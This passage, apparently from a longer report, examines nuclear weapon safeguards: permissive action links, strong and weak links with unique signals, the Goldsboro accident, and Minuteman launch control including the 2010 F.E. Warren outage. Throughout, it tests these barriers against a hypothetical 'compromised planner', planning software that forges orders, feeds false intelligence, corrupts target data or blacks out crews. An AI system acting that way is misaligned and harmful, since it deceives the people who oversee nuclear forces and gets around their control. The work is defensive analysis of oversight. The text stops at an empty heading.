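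A Pakistani brigadier told Agnew that his country kept control by storing warheads apart from missiles. Agnew disliked the idea because a man with a pickup truck could drive off with a warhead. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons carry code locks of Pakistani design, a claim outsiders cannot check. Separate storage looks better as a defense against compromised planning software, which cannot carry a warhead to a missile. Moving one is slow and involves many people who might ask why they are doing it.

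### The lock and the compromised planner

A PAL does well on two of the tests for a barrier against a compromised planner, because it requires a secret code and someone must enter that code into equipment connected to the weapon. Even a forged strike order with the right format and a plausible target would not give the planner the code. Guessing would not work either, because the planner cannot enter codes itself and the people entering its guesses would notice the repeated failures.

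This protection lasts only while the codes stay outside every system the planner can reach. A code that an officer reads from a sealed card is safe from software, but one that a computer generates, stores or forwards is only as safe as that computer. The locks need new codes from time to time, and a planner that could read the machine producing them would have the codes for a whole force at once, however long they were. Giving different codes to different groups of weapons limits the damage from a single leak, but not from a breach of that machine.

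Codes also move toward the weapons as a crisis develops. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the codes and that, if necessary, headquarters could release them to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the readiness and control that existed before the locks. Military commanders found this reassuring. But it means the lock protects best in peacetime, when few people are thinking of using the weapon, and may already be open in a crisis, when a forged order would be most believable.

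Feaver stresses that the message that unlocks a weapon is separate from the message that authorises an attack, which crews check by other means. Officials may agree to unlock a weapon much more readily than to order an attack. An adviser's proposal to unlock some weapons as a precaution would sound prudent if intelligence suggested that communications might soon fail. If that intelligence came from a compromised planner, honest people acting within their authority would pass the correct code to the weapon, and the lock would open as designed.

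A planner that wanted to prevent a lawful strike could use the locks to do it. Weapons that shut down after too many wrong codes will also shut down if a crew enters wrong codes in good faith, for instance from a corrupted list. A person has to start command disablement, so a believable false report that a base is about to fall could lead loyal troops to disable their own weapons. Automatic protection is less exposed to false reports because it reacts to physical tampering with the weapon, and no message can set it off.

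## Strong links, weak links and launch sensors in nuclear warheads

A permissive action link stops people who lack the code, but a crash, fire or lightning strike can still put stray current into a warhead's wiring. To guard against such accidents, American designers separately enclose the parts that set off the warhead in an electrical barrier. The arming signal can cross it only through strong links, switches that each close on one specific signal. They adopted this design after a run of accidents, the best known of them in North Carolina.

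### The Goldsboro bombs

Crews of the first nuclear bombs carried the nuclear material in a separate capsule and put it into the bomb shortly before use, often in flight, so a crash could set off the conventional explosive but not a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s, warheads had the nuclear material sealed inside, so electrical switches had to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion instead. According to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998), engineers then assumed that a fire would melt the solder and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon a dud. Neither assumption had a technical basis, and a short circuit could in fact cause further faults.

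On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 failed near Goldsboro. The bomber was on airborne alert, flying loaded in case of a surprise attack. Two Mk 39 hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. One came down on its parachute with little damage, while the other fell free and broke apart. Neither exploded, and five of the eight crew survived. A part containing uranium is still in the ground, and digging there requires the Air Force's permission.

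Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, later reviewed the accident in a memorandum that became public in 2013. Lincoln Daily News (2013) reported that the bomb had four safety mechanisms. One did not work in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more. The parachute opened and the trigger mechanisms engaged, much as they would have in a deliberate attack. Jones wrote that only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe.

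Both bombs had been set to "safe", but the force of the crash started mechanical arming actions, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014), which published a declassified Sandia report. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that searchers found the second bomb's switch on "arm", probably because the impact had turned it, but that damage to the contacts had made the switch ineffective.

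People still disagree about how close this accident came to a nuclear explosion. Arms Control Wonk (2013) summarises Jones as finding that three of four devices failed, although one of the three could never have worked in flight. The second bomb's switch probably turned only when the bomb hit the ground and broke up, which counts in the design's favour. Jones's alarm still looks justified, because the same kind of switch held on one bomb and moved on the other, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anything but luck made the difference.

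Sandia had already designed a modification that would have helped. Stevens, the retired Sandia engineer, recalls that the kit was on its way to the Air Force when the crash happened, and that bombs of this type came off alert until crews had installed it. He knew of no procedure for checking that units installed such kits promptly.

A smaller incident in 1962 exposed the same weakness. After an alert at an overseas base, crews found the safety switches on four bombs in the armed position. A Sandia investigator spent seven months tracing the cause to a loose nut that had connected an unused radar-heating circuit in the aircraft to an arming line. Most safety switches of the period ran on the aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply, so almost any stray contact could operate them.

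### One in a billion and one in a million

Two more B-52 crashes, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattered radioactive material widely. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the armed forces with the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. The Department of Defense still uses them in much the same form. The chance must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. A detonation counts if its nuclear yield exceeds the energy of four pounds of TNT.

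Normal conditions include the jolt of a missile launch or a container falling two inches. Accidents include aircraft crashes, lightning, shipboard fires and bullets. Both limits apply only before the weapon receives its enabling signals, so they do not protect against a mistaken order that a crew carries out.

The United States counts 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. The weapons involved did not meet the modern limit. If each accident had involved one weapon that just met it, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion across all 32 would have been about 1 in 31,000.

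### Following the arming signal

Designers try to meet the limits with four principles, which are easiest to see by following a signal into the warhead. The simplified diagram in Wolfgang's *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012) does not show any real weapon.

The signal first reaches a barrier that isolates the parts essential for detonation, a principle called isolation. Engineers call the space inside the barrier the exclusion region. As Plummer and Greenwood point out, a perfect barrier would make a warhead perfectly safe but also useless, so the signal needs a way through. It passes an ordinary safety switch and then two strong links, one after the other. A person's action closes one strong link, and the motion of a real flight normally closes the other. Under the principle of incompatibility, each strong link responds only to a pattern that lightning or a damaged cable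 is very unlikely to produce.

Even if the signal passes the strong links, the warhead cannot fire without an intact weak link, a part designed to fail early in an accident. A common choice is the capacitor that stores the charge for the detonators, built from materials that melt at fairly low temperatures. Wolfgang compares the strong links to a steel padlock and the weak link to an ice cream bar. In a fuel fire, the ice cream melts long before the padlock gives way. Once the weak link fails, the weapon is permanently unable to fire, which is the principle of inoperability.

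A weak link must be close enough to the strong link to be exposed to the same fire. With the first strong links, from the early 1970s, the capacitor that served as the weak link was sometimes some distance away, so a local hot spot could have ruined the strong link first. A later design solved this with a small explosive pellet that is kept out of line between the detonator and the main charge. The detonator cannot set off the charge unless the pellet is in place, and the pellet also serves as the weak link in a fire.

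### Multiplying the odds

The fourth principle, independence, lets designers multiply failure probabilities. They aim for each strong link to fail in no more than about one in 1,000 accidents, so two that fail independently would both fail in about one in a million. In normal conditions the ordinary switch is a third safeguard, which lowers the probability to about one in a billion. Wolfgang assumes that the switch gives no protection in a crash.

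Even a small fraction of failures with a shared cause would push the combined chance above the one-in-a-million limit. If one in 100 of each link's failures came from something that defeated both, such as a flaw in a common part, both would fail about once in 91,000 accidents, eleven times as often as the limit allows. Even if only one failure in 1,000 had a shared cause, the combined chance would be double the limit. Links that each failed once in 10,000 accidents would provide some margin, since about one failure in 100 could have a shared cause before the combined chance reached one in a million.

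Designers therefore use two different mechanisms with two different patterns. They also avoid using one weapon's pattern for human intent as another weapon's pattern for flight, because both weapons might travel on the same aircraft. Ideally each strong link would have its own weak link, but Plummer and Greenwood concede that there is not always room.

Dividing the job between two links also makes testing more practical. As a rule of thumb, 3,000 tests without a failure give 95 percent confidence that a part fails less than once in 1,000 tries. Showing one in a million the same way would take about three million tests, far more parts than anyone would build. Donnell (2011) also acknowledges in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that no number of destructive tests could cover every possible accident. The one-in-a-million figure is a design target based on engineering analysis, not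 a measured rate.

### A pattern that accidents rarely make

Sandia calls the signal that closes a strong link the unique signal. It is a sequence of 24 steps of two kinds, such as long and short electrical pulses. Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare it to a maze with one simple choice at each step and no way back. One wrong step locks the switch in its safe position, and in most designs no later signal can free it.

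Coin flips would produce a given sequence of 24 long and short pulses about once in 17 million attempts, but damaged wiring does not produce pulses at random in this way. If the designers had picked 23 long pulses followed by one short one, a fault that produced long pulses 23 times out of 24 would match that sequence about once in 64 attempts. A strictly alternating sequence would be even worse, because a loose wire swinging between two contacts might produce it every time.

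Designers therefore use the two kinds of pulse equally often and avoid long runs, repetition and symmetry. A fault that produces one kind more often than the other is then less likely to generate the sequence than random coin tosses would be. The sequence is also long enough to allow for unnoticed weaknesses. If one of these made an accidental match 1,000 times more likely, the chance would still be about 1 in 17,000, well below the failure rate that designers allow for the switch itself.

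Some strong links can be reset, so a faulty circuit could make repeated attempts to operate them. The designers assumed that such a fault might go unnoticed for 30 days. One resettable strong link uses 47 steps.

With this method, designers don't have to worry about how most of the equipment between the crew and the weapon fails, as long as the cables and computers pass on one step at a time and hold no copy of the pattern. *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* (1988), a Sandia report, found that analysts often overlooked links between the steps, which can make an accidental match more likely. Cooper, in *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals*, warned that storing the signal in an intermediate memory could create false confidence if done badly. Crew training uses a different signal in case part of the system records the real one and releases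 it later.

For the same reason, the pattern for the strong link that represents human intent cannot be stored in the weapon, and a person must enter it. Typing 24 steps invites errors. One switch used an eight-key shortcut, but software had to expand the keystrokes into the full pattern, which brought back the stored knowledge that the rule excludes. Spray and Cooper preferred a separate object, such as a plug-in key or a card, that the operator inserts into a reader when the pattern is needed.

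Some bombs hold the pattern in a temporary memory after the crew enters it and pass it to the strong link only after release. This lets a crew that turns back make the bomb safe again, but the pattern is inside the weapon for part of the flight, which complicates the rule against storing it there. Spray and Cooper accepted this arrangement but treated the memory as a part that needs special care.

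### Sensing a real flight

The other strong link normally depends on the weapon's path. Sensors in a missile warhead can detect the acceleration of launch, the fall through space and the slowing on re-entry into the atmosphere. If these occur in the expected order, the sensing system releases the pattern that closes the link. This pattern is often stored in the weapon, unlike the intent pattern.

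Sensors of this kind predate the Goldsboro accident, which showed why they were not enough. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same motion as one that a crew drops on purpose. Donnell explains that designers added the human intent signal for this reason. The flight sensor still protects a weapon on the ground, where a fire or a lightning strike cannot reproduce the motion of a launch.

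Sandia took years to spread the new arrangement through the arsenal. In 1998, Plummer and Greenwood reported that the oldest American weapons still had no strong links that responded to a unique signal, partly because their firing systems had no space for them. By 2012, according to Wolfgang, all modern weapons in the stockpile followed the principles.

### Why a strong link is not a lock

A strong link closes when it receives the right pattern, whoever sent it. The pattern works like a combination, but it is usually unclassified and permanently fixed. It doesn't need to be secret because it protects against accidental signals, such as those caused by lightning. Spray and Cooper say that the seals and indicators on the crew's equipment are there for the "friendly fiddler", someone who touches the wrong control by accident, and not for a determined adversary.

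Permissive action link (PAL) codes, which are part of use control, are secret, and their custodians can change them. Stevens reports that Sandia has always kept use control apart from safety features, with separate hardware and development groups. Both use open switches in the warhead's wiring, but a safety switch should stay open as late as possible, ideally until the attack is irrevocable, while a use-control switch should close soon after authorisation so that the force is ready.

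The two demands conflicted in the B61-5, the first bomb with the new safety hardware, when NATO's F-4 aircraft carried it on alert. The ageing F-4 could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to enter the signal along with the PAL code. The Air Force instead bypassed the strong link at loading, so the bombs stood on peacetime alert with one of their two safety features disabled. By the designers' arithmetic, this raised the chance of a detonation in an accident from one in a million to about one in 1,000. The remaining safety feature was presumably the flight sensor, a type that an accidental drop can trigger.

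Donnell has argued that integrating safety and use control more fully would improve both. Integration might save space and close gaps between them, but Stevens's separation of the two makes it less likely that one design error would defeat both the accident protection and the lock.

### What they add against a compromised planner

Judged by the three questions in the bank-vault example, strong links do badly on secrecy, because a compromised planner could know the pattern, but better on requiring a physical act. If the pattern exists only on a key or card that a person must insert, software cannot supply it by sending a message. Engineers banned storing the pattern in the connecting equipment because they feared electrical faults, but the ban also keeps it from an intruder in that equipment. An upgrade that put the pattern into a computer for convenience would remove this protection, and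 the loss might not show up in accident statistics for decades.

A forged order could still persuade the person with the key to use it, as it could persuade a certified pair of technicians. The flight requirement is harder to get around, because false data cannot make a warhead in a bunker accelerate like a missile. Deceiving the staff at a storage site would therefore not be enough to cause a nuclear explosion there. A planner that wanted one would need a real launch or drop, so it would have to get past the crews and all the other barriers between an order and a take-off. Once a weapon is in flight, the sensors offer no further protection, because they detect motion and cannot distinguish a lawful target from a false one.

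Donnell mentions a possible remedy, a warhead that would detonate only at the correct location and perhaps at the correct time. This would keep a stray weapon from detonating, but it would stop a falsified attack only if the warhead's coordinates came from somewhere other than the planning software.

Like a PAL that shuts down after too many wrong codes, a strong link that locks up could help a planner stop a lawful strike. The planner would only need to interfere with the signals on their way to the weapon, without knowing the pattern.

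## Minuteman launch control and the 2010 F.E. Warren outage

The Minuteman III, the land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) of the United States, has its coded lock in the launch system instead of the warhead. As a further barrier, two crews in separate places normally have to vote for a launch, and other crews can block an unauthorised vote. In October 2010 a badly seated circuit card cut all five crews of a squadron off from their 50 missiles, and for about 45 minutes none of them could have blocked an unauthorised vote.

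### Fifty silos and five crews

A full squadron has 50 missiles in unmanned silos and five underground launch control centres, each with a crew of two officers. Each centre is primarily responsible for ten missiles but can monitor all 50 and take over another centre's missiles. Buried cables connect the centres to the silos, which are at least three miles apart, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, an enthusiast's article about the crews' consoles.

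Los Alamos National Laboratory counts 45 centres, 400 missiles and 90 officers on duty at any time across the whole force. F.E. Warren, an Air Force base in Wyoming, has three squadrons with five centres each, and in 2010 it had 150 missiles. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), a story from the military's press service, mistakenly gave the base 450 missiles, then the total for all three missile bases. The outage affected a third of the base's missiles and a ninth of the 450 in the force at the time.

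### From the order to the launch

The order reaches a centre as an emergency action message. The message is under 200 characters long, according to Lauren Borja's *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force* (2020). The console sounds an alarm and discards duplicate copies. Both officers must then authenticate the order by comparing it with codes from a safe that has two locks.

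The crew then enables the missiles. Wiese quotes a code controller, Major Christopher Picinni, who likens this to cocking a single-action pistol. One part of the enable code is stored in a panel in the centre, and the other, the unlock code, arrives in the order. After the crew enters the unlock code, the console generates six random letters and shows three to each officer, who must type them back. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) allow at most four seconds for typing, so one officer would struggle to type all six alone.

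The crew can now turn the keyed launch switch. They must operate three other switches at the same time, all within two seconds, which takes four hands. Older centres instead placed the two key switches far apart. At the Delta One centre, now a museum, they were 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. The present console seats the officers side by side, so its designers had to make the task impossible for one person using both hands.

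Nuclear Companion describes parts of this sequence as a guess from unclassified material, but Air Force accounts confirm the main steps. The crew needs a code from outside, and both officers must act together.

Their action sends a launch vote, and a second vote from another centre commits the missile to launch. Gas generators push the 80-ton silo door open, and the missile, which nobody can recall after launch, reaches its target about half an hour later.

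The first vote starts a timer at the missile. If the timer runs out before a second vote comes, the missile launches on that single vote, unless another crew has blocked it. The designers wanted the force to work even if an attack had left only one centre standing. Picinni says that "one crew can't launch by themselves", but this is true only while another crew can see the vote and respond. The Air Force sets the timer to at least 30 minutes so that other crews have time to notice a lone vote.

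### Blocking a launch, and overruling a crew that refuses

A crew in any of the squadron's launch control centres can block a launch by sending an inhibit command. The inhibit switch has a plastic cover that crews normally left open because the safety rules required instant access, according to the University of Arkansas Press' *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description*, written by a retired Air Force maintenance chief. Under current rules, crews must start inhibiting immediately if they see an unauthorised enable or launch command.

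At least two centres must be able to monitor and inhibit each silo. If only one can, both of its officers must stay awake under special procedures, or someone must go to the silo and lock a safety switch by hand. The manual lock is also required if a missile stops responding to inhibit commands, or if one centre could send a launch command that no other centre could stop.

In the early years the last resort was cruder, but no software fault could have disabled it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and later a Princeton researcher, described it in a 2015 reply to the Air Force (Blair (2015)). A security team would drive to the silo, park its truck on the lid with the gearbox in neutral, and hope that the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew sideways. Blair says teams did this several times in the Cold War, after false signs of a launch.

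A rogue or mistaken crew could use the power to inhibit launches to block a lawful one, so the system lets several centres overrule a centre that inhibits. No single crew should be able to start a nuclear war or prevent the president from fighting one, and both guarantees depend on the other crews being alive and connected.

### The launch aircraft

If an attack destroyed all the ground centres, an aircraft could still launch the missiles. The Airborne Launch Control System, which flies on the Navy's E-6, sends commands by radio to receivers at the silos. It can also supply the second vote if only one ground centre survives.

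Someone could try to send a silo forged commands by radio, so in normal operation the ground centres continuously inhibit commands from the aircraft. Each silo also has a "hold-off" timer that the crews must not let reach zero unless their orders permit it. Presumably the timer runs down when signals from the centres stop arriving, and the silo then starts to accept commands by radio. This is the right behaviour in a nuclear war, when the loss of signals would probably mean that the centres had been destroyed, but a broken cable would also stop the signals.

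The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Airborne Launch Control System* (2022) protect the codes on board by splitting the secret data between two memory units. These go into equipment secured by two locks, and no one person may open both locks. The launch switch must stay off until the crew has authenticated an order. People who handle certain code documents may not serve as airborne launch crew until the codes expire. An aircraft ready for this mission may not wait on the ground at a base with active missile wings.

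According to the Nautilus Institute, the Air Force tests the system with yearly launches commanded from the air and twice-yearly simulated launches in the silos, which test everything except ignition.

### Rivet Save and the eight zeros

Until 1977 each centre held everything it needed to enable its missiles, without an unlock code from outside. Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, began requiring an outside code mostly because of money. It wanted fewer crew members, and a programme called Rivet Save cut their number by a third. Those who remained had to return to duty more often, so the command decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in breach of the two-person rule.

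According to the command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, Rivet Save needed two changes to prevent an unauthorised launch while one officer slept. First the enable code had to be removed from the centres, and then a new panel had to be installed that worked only with a code sent in the launch order. The aim, in the history's words, was to end each centre's "independent launch capability".

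Today, one of the two officers may still sleep, but both must be awake when the safe containing the authentication codes is open, when a code may have leaked, when the blast door is unsecured or when most kinds of visitor are present. A two-person team also checks the numbered seals on the launch equipment at every crew change.

Accounts of the old code differ. Blair claimed that before 1977 the enable panel had to show 00000000 and that every crew knew it. The Air Force replied in a document prepared for Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman.

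Blair had good documentary evidence. The June 1973 version of an unclassified technical manual states that the code switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions, and it shows a panel with eight switches in that position. The launch checklist from that period includes a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. By March 1978, the manual gave the normal setting as P7P7P7P7P7P7, and the checklist included a step for inserting an unlock code. The Air Force illustrated its reply with the later panel. Blair also remembered the zeros from serving on a launch crew from 1972 to 1974.

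Some evidence also supports the Air Force. A reader with detailed knowledge of the equipment, commenting on Nuclear Companion's article, insists that the code was never eight zeros because the panel had only six dials. The 1978 setting does consist of six pairs, so this reader may be remembering the panel that replaced Blair's. The stronger evidence is in the 1973 manual, according to which turning the switch released a "secure code" from inside the panel. That would mean the zeros were a resting position and the real code was hidden in the hardware.

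The defence does not answer the larger point. Whether the crew dialled the zeros or left them alone, two officers needed nothing from outside the centre to send an enable command. The command admits this in its own history, where it explains why it moved the code.

### 23 October 2010

All five centres in a squadron communicate with the silos over shared cables, so each has its own time slot in which it requests and receives the missiles' status. In the early hours of 23 October 2010, one centre of the 319th Missile Squadron at F.E. Warren began transmitting out of turn.

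The cause was a circuit card that a worker had installed about ten hours earlier in the centre's computer, the Weapon System Processor. The card had come loose or had never been fully in, leaving a gap of a sixteenth of an inch, according to Air Force records that VICE News reviewed. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the result was like 50 people speaking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

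All five crews then saw their missiles as "down". Shortly before 2 a.m. a lieutenant phoned a support centre and said, "we… have no idea what's happening right now". Another officer was shouting orders in the background, and the lieutenant hung up. At 3:17 a caller woke a colonel to say that nothing had launched and nobody was dead. The explanation was that "nobody could see nothing".

The crews needed about 45 minutes to find and isolate the fault. They put all 50 missiles under one centre's control, and soon every centre except the faulty one was back on the network. Television cameras at the silos had shown that the missiles were still there, and guards went out to check each site, which took several hours. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) quotes a report in The Atlantic that the intrusion alarms had also gone offline.

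The Air Force had a similar failure on 5 June 1998, when it briefly lost the ability to monitor a whole squadron while workers were installing circuit cards. The same thing happened on 28 August. Its report traced both failures to a loose card in the same type of computer and recommended a better installation procedure and a study of hardware changes. The 2010 investigators found that the Air Force had never carried out some of these recommendations, which might have prevented or shortened the new outage.

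In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on repairs, including hardware to detect jamming on the line, mechanical parts to hold the cards in place, and updated software. According to the retired maintenance chief, consoles from about 1968 had an alarm that sounded when two centres used the same time slot. Either the later consoles no longer had that alarm or it did not help with this kind of fault.

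### How dangerous the outage was

The Air Force found no sign of tampering and said there was never any danger of an unauthorised launch and that the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected". The American Security Project reported that General Carrol Chandler called the fault "a fairly difficult problem to troubleshoot and solve" but praised the base for solving it within an hour. John Noonan, a former launch officer from the same base, was more critical in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer*. In some 300 shifts, Noonan had seen a single missile drop out three or four times, compared with 50 at once in this outage.

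The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* also argued that the outage was not alarming, but from the opposite political side. Some Republicans were using the outage as an argument against New START, an arms treaty with Russia that the Senate had not yet approved. The Federation answered that the missiles "were never out of control" and could not have launched themselves. The 50 warheads made up about 3 percent of the ready arsenal, fewer than become unavailable when a Trident submarine enters port, and aircraft could have launched the missiles if necessary.

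This convincingly answers the fear that the United States had lost its deterrent, which concerns the "always" half of positive control. Blair and Borja worried about the "never" half. In an opinion article that Gulf News reprinted as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, Blair pointed out that the crews could not tell whether an enemy was trying to launch the missiles. He wrote that the missiles fire on a short stream of computer code and "are indifferent about the code's source".

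Borja identified the most serious gap, which was that the ground centres could no longer send the signals that block the airborne channel. If somebody had imitated the aircraft's launch command and broadcast it, the crews could not have stopped it. Borja was therefore alarmed that an aircraft could still have launched these missiles, a fact that reassured the Federation.

It is unclear how far the radio channel had opened. The public accounts of the outage do not give the length of the hold-off timer, and if it runs for longer than 45 minutes, the silos may never have started listening. An impostor would also have needed valid codes, which the outage did not expose, so the night was not a near-launch. But the outage took one of the main barriers against an unauthorized launch away from every crew at once, leaving only the codes to prevent one.

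The outage also contradicts an official claim. Wiese quotes a senior evaluator at the same base as saying there are "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system". Having five centres gives good protection against bombs, because a warhead that destroys one leaves the others. But the centres share one communication line, so a fault on it can affect all five at once, which is a common-cause failure.

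If each of the other four crews missed an unauthorised vote one time in 100 (an invented figure), and their lapses were independent, all four would miss it once in 100 million times. If the three blackouts of 1998 and 2010 each lasted 45 minutes, the chance that a particular squadron was dark at a particular moment, averaged over twelve years and nine squadrons, was about 1 in 420,000. That is some 240 times the chance of four independent lapses. It is still small, but it assumes that the blackout and the attack coincide by luck, and someone who could cause a blackout on purpose would choose when it happened.

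President Obama ordered a wider search for such weaknesses. The resulting report, *Red Domino*, is still secret, and people who know its contents disagree about them. Blair, citing officials involved, wrote that internet connections at the silos could have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance, disabling them for days or weeks. Robert Morris, a retired colonel and co-author of the report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". VICE News also describes the system as having no internet connection. The weakness Blair describes would let hackers disable missiles, which is much less dangerous than letting them launch missiles.

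Borja and the Federation both doubt that the missiles need to be ready to launch within minutes. Borja suggests routinely using the manual silo locks that maintenance teams now apply only during repairs. A team would then have to visit each silo before a launch, which could take hours. That delay is unacceptable to the Air Force, which wants the option of launching before incoming missiles land. But the locks would be the strongest available barrier against an intruder in the network, because a remote command cannot turn a manual switch.

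### Rogue crews, broken computers and forged orders

The table shows what the public rules imply for four kinds of failure, assuming the equipment otherwise works as the Air Force describes.

| Failure | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| One rogue crew | Refuse to turn its keys. Send inhibit commands until other crews overrule it. With a valid unlock code, cast one vote. | Enable missiles without the unlock code. Launch before other crews have had at least 30 minutes to inhibit. |
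| Two rogue crews | With a valid unlock code, cast both votes and launch without waiting for the timer. | Get the unlock code from their own equipment. |
| A failed computer | Jam the shared line, so that five crews lose sight of 50 missiles and can neither vote nor inhibit. | Supply the unlock code or turn the keys. Prevent a launch from the air. |
| A forged order | If it passes authentication and carries the right unlock code, bring about a launch by honest crews. | Enable missiles with a wrong unlock code. Convince crews whose sealed codes do not match. |

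Two rogue crews are more dangerous than one because their votes can arrive close together and leave the other crews little time to respond. To make this unlikely, the designers put the crews miles apart and withheld the code from all of them. No person or courier team may handle a combination of codes that would be enough to enable or launch a missile. The Air Force also separates the people who prepare codes from the places where the codes are used, so anyone who has seen the current code values needs an escort to enter a coded centre or silo.

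A forged order that looked genuine would deceive all five crews at once, so none of them would have a reason to inhibit the launch. The defence would then depend entirely on whether a compromised planner could get access to the authentication codes or the unlock code.

### The planner's way in through target data

A planner that cannot cause a launch might still change where a missile goes. Each Minuteman III stores four sets of target data, and in peacetime the Air Force aims the missiles at the open ocean so that an accidental launch would not hit another country. Blair said that switching from ocean targets to wartime targets was like changing television channels.

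The console can also receive new target data electronically. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026) says that two communications systems can pass targeting messages directly to the console's weapon-control computer, which works out the new settings and sends them to the missile. Crews must halt certain unauthorised data changes as soon as they see signs of them, but a change that came through the proper channel in the proper format would show no such signs.

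The launch order is better isolated. A former missile crew commander, commenting on Nuclear Companion's article, stresses that the computer that receives orders has no electronic link that could start or block a launch. People have to transfer the instruction themselves. Each workstation's keyboard connects to only one of the two computers at a time.

Some of the Air Force programs that generate target and war-plan data have no nuclear safety certificate. Separate, certified programs verify their output, so the Air Force does not have to trust the generator fully. The same arrangement would suit other planning systems. Two-person teams carry the finished discs to the bases. While the developers write critical software, an independent contractor analyses it for anything that could contribute to an unauthorised launch or send a warhead outside the boundary of its planned target. If a crew finds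 the wrong program loaded at a silo, the rules require them to take the missile off alert and make sure it cannot launch.

These checks protect well against corrupted code and garbled data, but they assume the planned target is correct. If a compromised planner persuaded a lawful staff to approve a false target, the certified program would confirm that the data matched the plan, and the missile would fly accurately to the wrong place. The missile would still need a real launch order, so the false target alone could not start a war.

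### Sentinel

The Air Force intends to replace the whole Minuteman system with a new missile, Sentinel, which Borja's article calls by its earlier name, the Ground-Based Strategic Deterrent. Minuteman was still on duty in 2026, and Global Strike Command's software instruction from April of that year sets out the procedures for Minuteman III. The instruction also assigns one headquarters office to oversee software for "advanced missile systems", in the same categories that Minuteman uses, including targeting, flight and crew console programs. Sentinel will probably keep this basic division of labour, though the Air Force has published much less about its launch controls than about Minuteman's.

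By 2024 the Air Force planned to replace Minuteman's old copper cables with fibre-optic lines. Werner Dahm, who chaired the Air Force's scientific advisory board, said in 2016 that future nuclear weapon systems would be "network-connected" and "cyber-enabled". VICE News asked nearly a dozen independent experts about this wording, and all found it troubling. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment said that no one can fully protect networked devices and that the advantages of networking these weapons were unclear. A 2017 Pentagon report also advised against making new nuclear systems "networked by default".

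Some officers think Minuteman is safe because it is old, which Picinni's colleagues who manage the codes call "protection through antiquity". Borja rejects this, noting that criminals distributed the first ransomware on floppy discs in 1989. Testers of other decades-old military systems also found that upgrades not foreseen in the original security plan could open a way in. Age limits how much an intruder can do with a machine, but it also makes parts scarce and gives the designers no chance to remove old weaknesses.

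New equipment introduces new faults. Commercial components are cheaper, but they come from supply chains in many countries and need frequent updates, which are hard to make on a missile on constant alert. In tests in 2015, a new family of satellite terminals failed to receive some nuclear emergency messages and corrupted others. Borja argues for dealing with these problems during design. A review of safety-critical software found that most errors enter during design, go unnoticed until testing and cost more the longer they last.

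In 2010 the crews worked out which centre was faulty and cut it off. Andrew Futter, who studies nuclear weapons and cybersecurity at the University of Leicester, also fears that operators of a more complex system will not understand it well enough to do that.

The first question for Sentinel's designers is whether launch votes, inhibit commands and status reports should share a line. They did on Minuteman, so one loose card could interrupt them all. Fibre would carry the signals faster but would not separate them. A second, simpler path for inhibit commands alone would have preserved the crews' ability to block a launch during the 2010 outage, but it would have required burying and guarding another cable.

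## Who can order nuclear use, and how crews check the order

Minuteman, submarine and bomber crews can check an emergency action message against sealed codes to tell whether it is genuine, but they cannot tell whether the president had good reason to send it. The evidence behind a nuclear order comes through a separate chain of sensors, computers and advisers, which carried false warnings of Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980.

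### From warning to order

Only the president can order American forces to use nuclear weapons, and legally the president does not need the agreement of Congress, the secretary of defense or any general. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but nobody knows what would happen if one did. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that he would have responded to an illegal order by saying he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know.

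An order could come in many circumstances, including a conventional war that was going badly, but fear of a surprise missile attack shaped the system. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch within about a minute. Ground radars detect the missiles some minutes later, once they rise above the horizon. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, judges whether the signals amount to an attack. If an attack seems possible, duty officers set up a conference call that brings in more senior commanders and eventually the president.

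A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase, known as the football, that contains prepared attack options. Senior commanders would explain the options and advise the president, who may cut this consultation short or skip it.

Next, the president has to prove their identity. An officer at the Pentagon's command centre reads out a challenge, and the president answers from a card of codes. The command centre then turns the decision into an emergency action message, which tells the crews which attack option to carry out, and sends it over several separate networks.

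Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, describes what crews do, using an instruction that his institute obtained from Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces. Crews must receive, decode, validate, authenticate and verify the message, then unlock any permissive action links, before they reach steps such as the Minuteman key turns and launch votes. Under the instruction, test flights should begin with a practice message where feasible, so that crews rehearse the whole sequence.

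### What authentication proves

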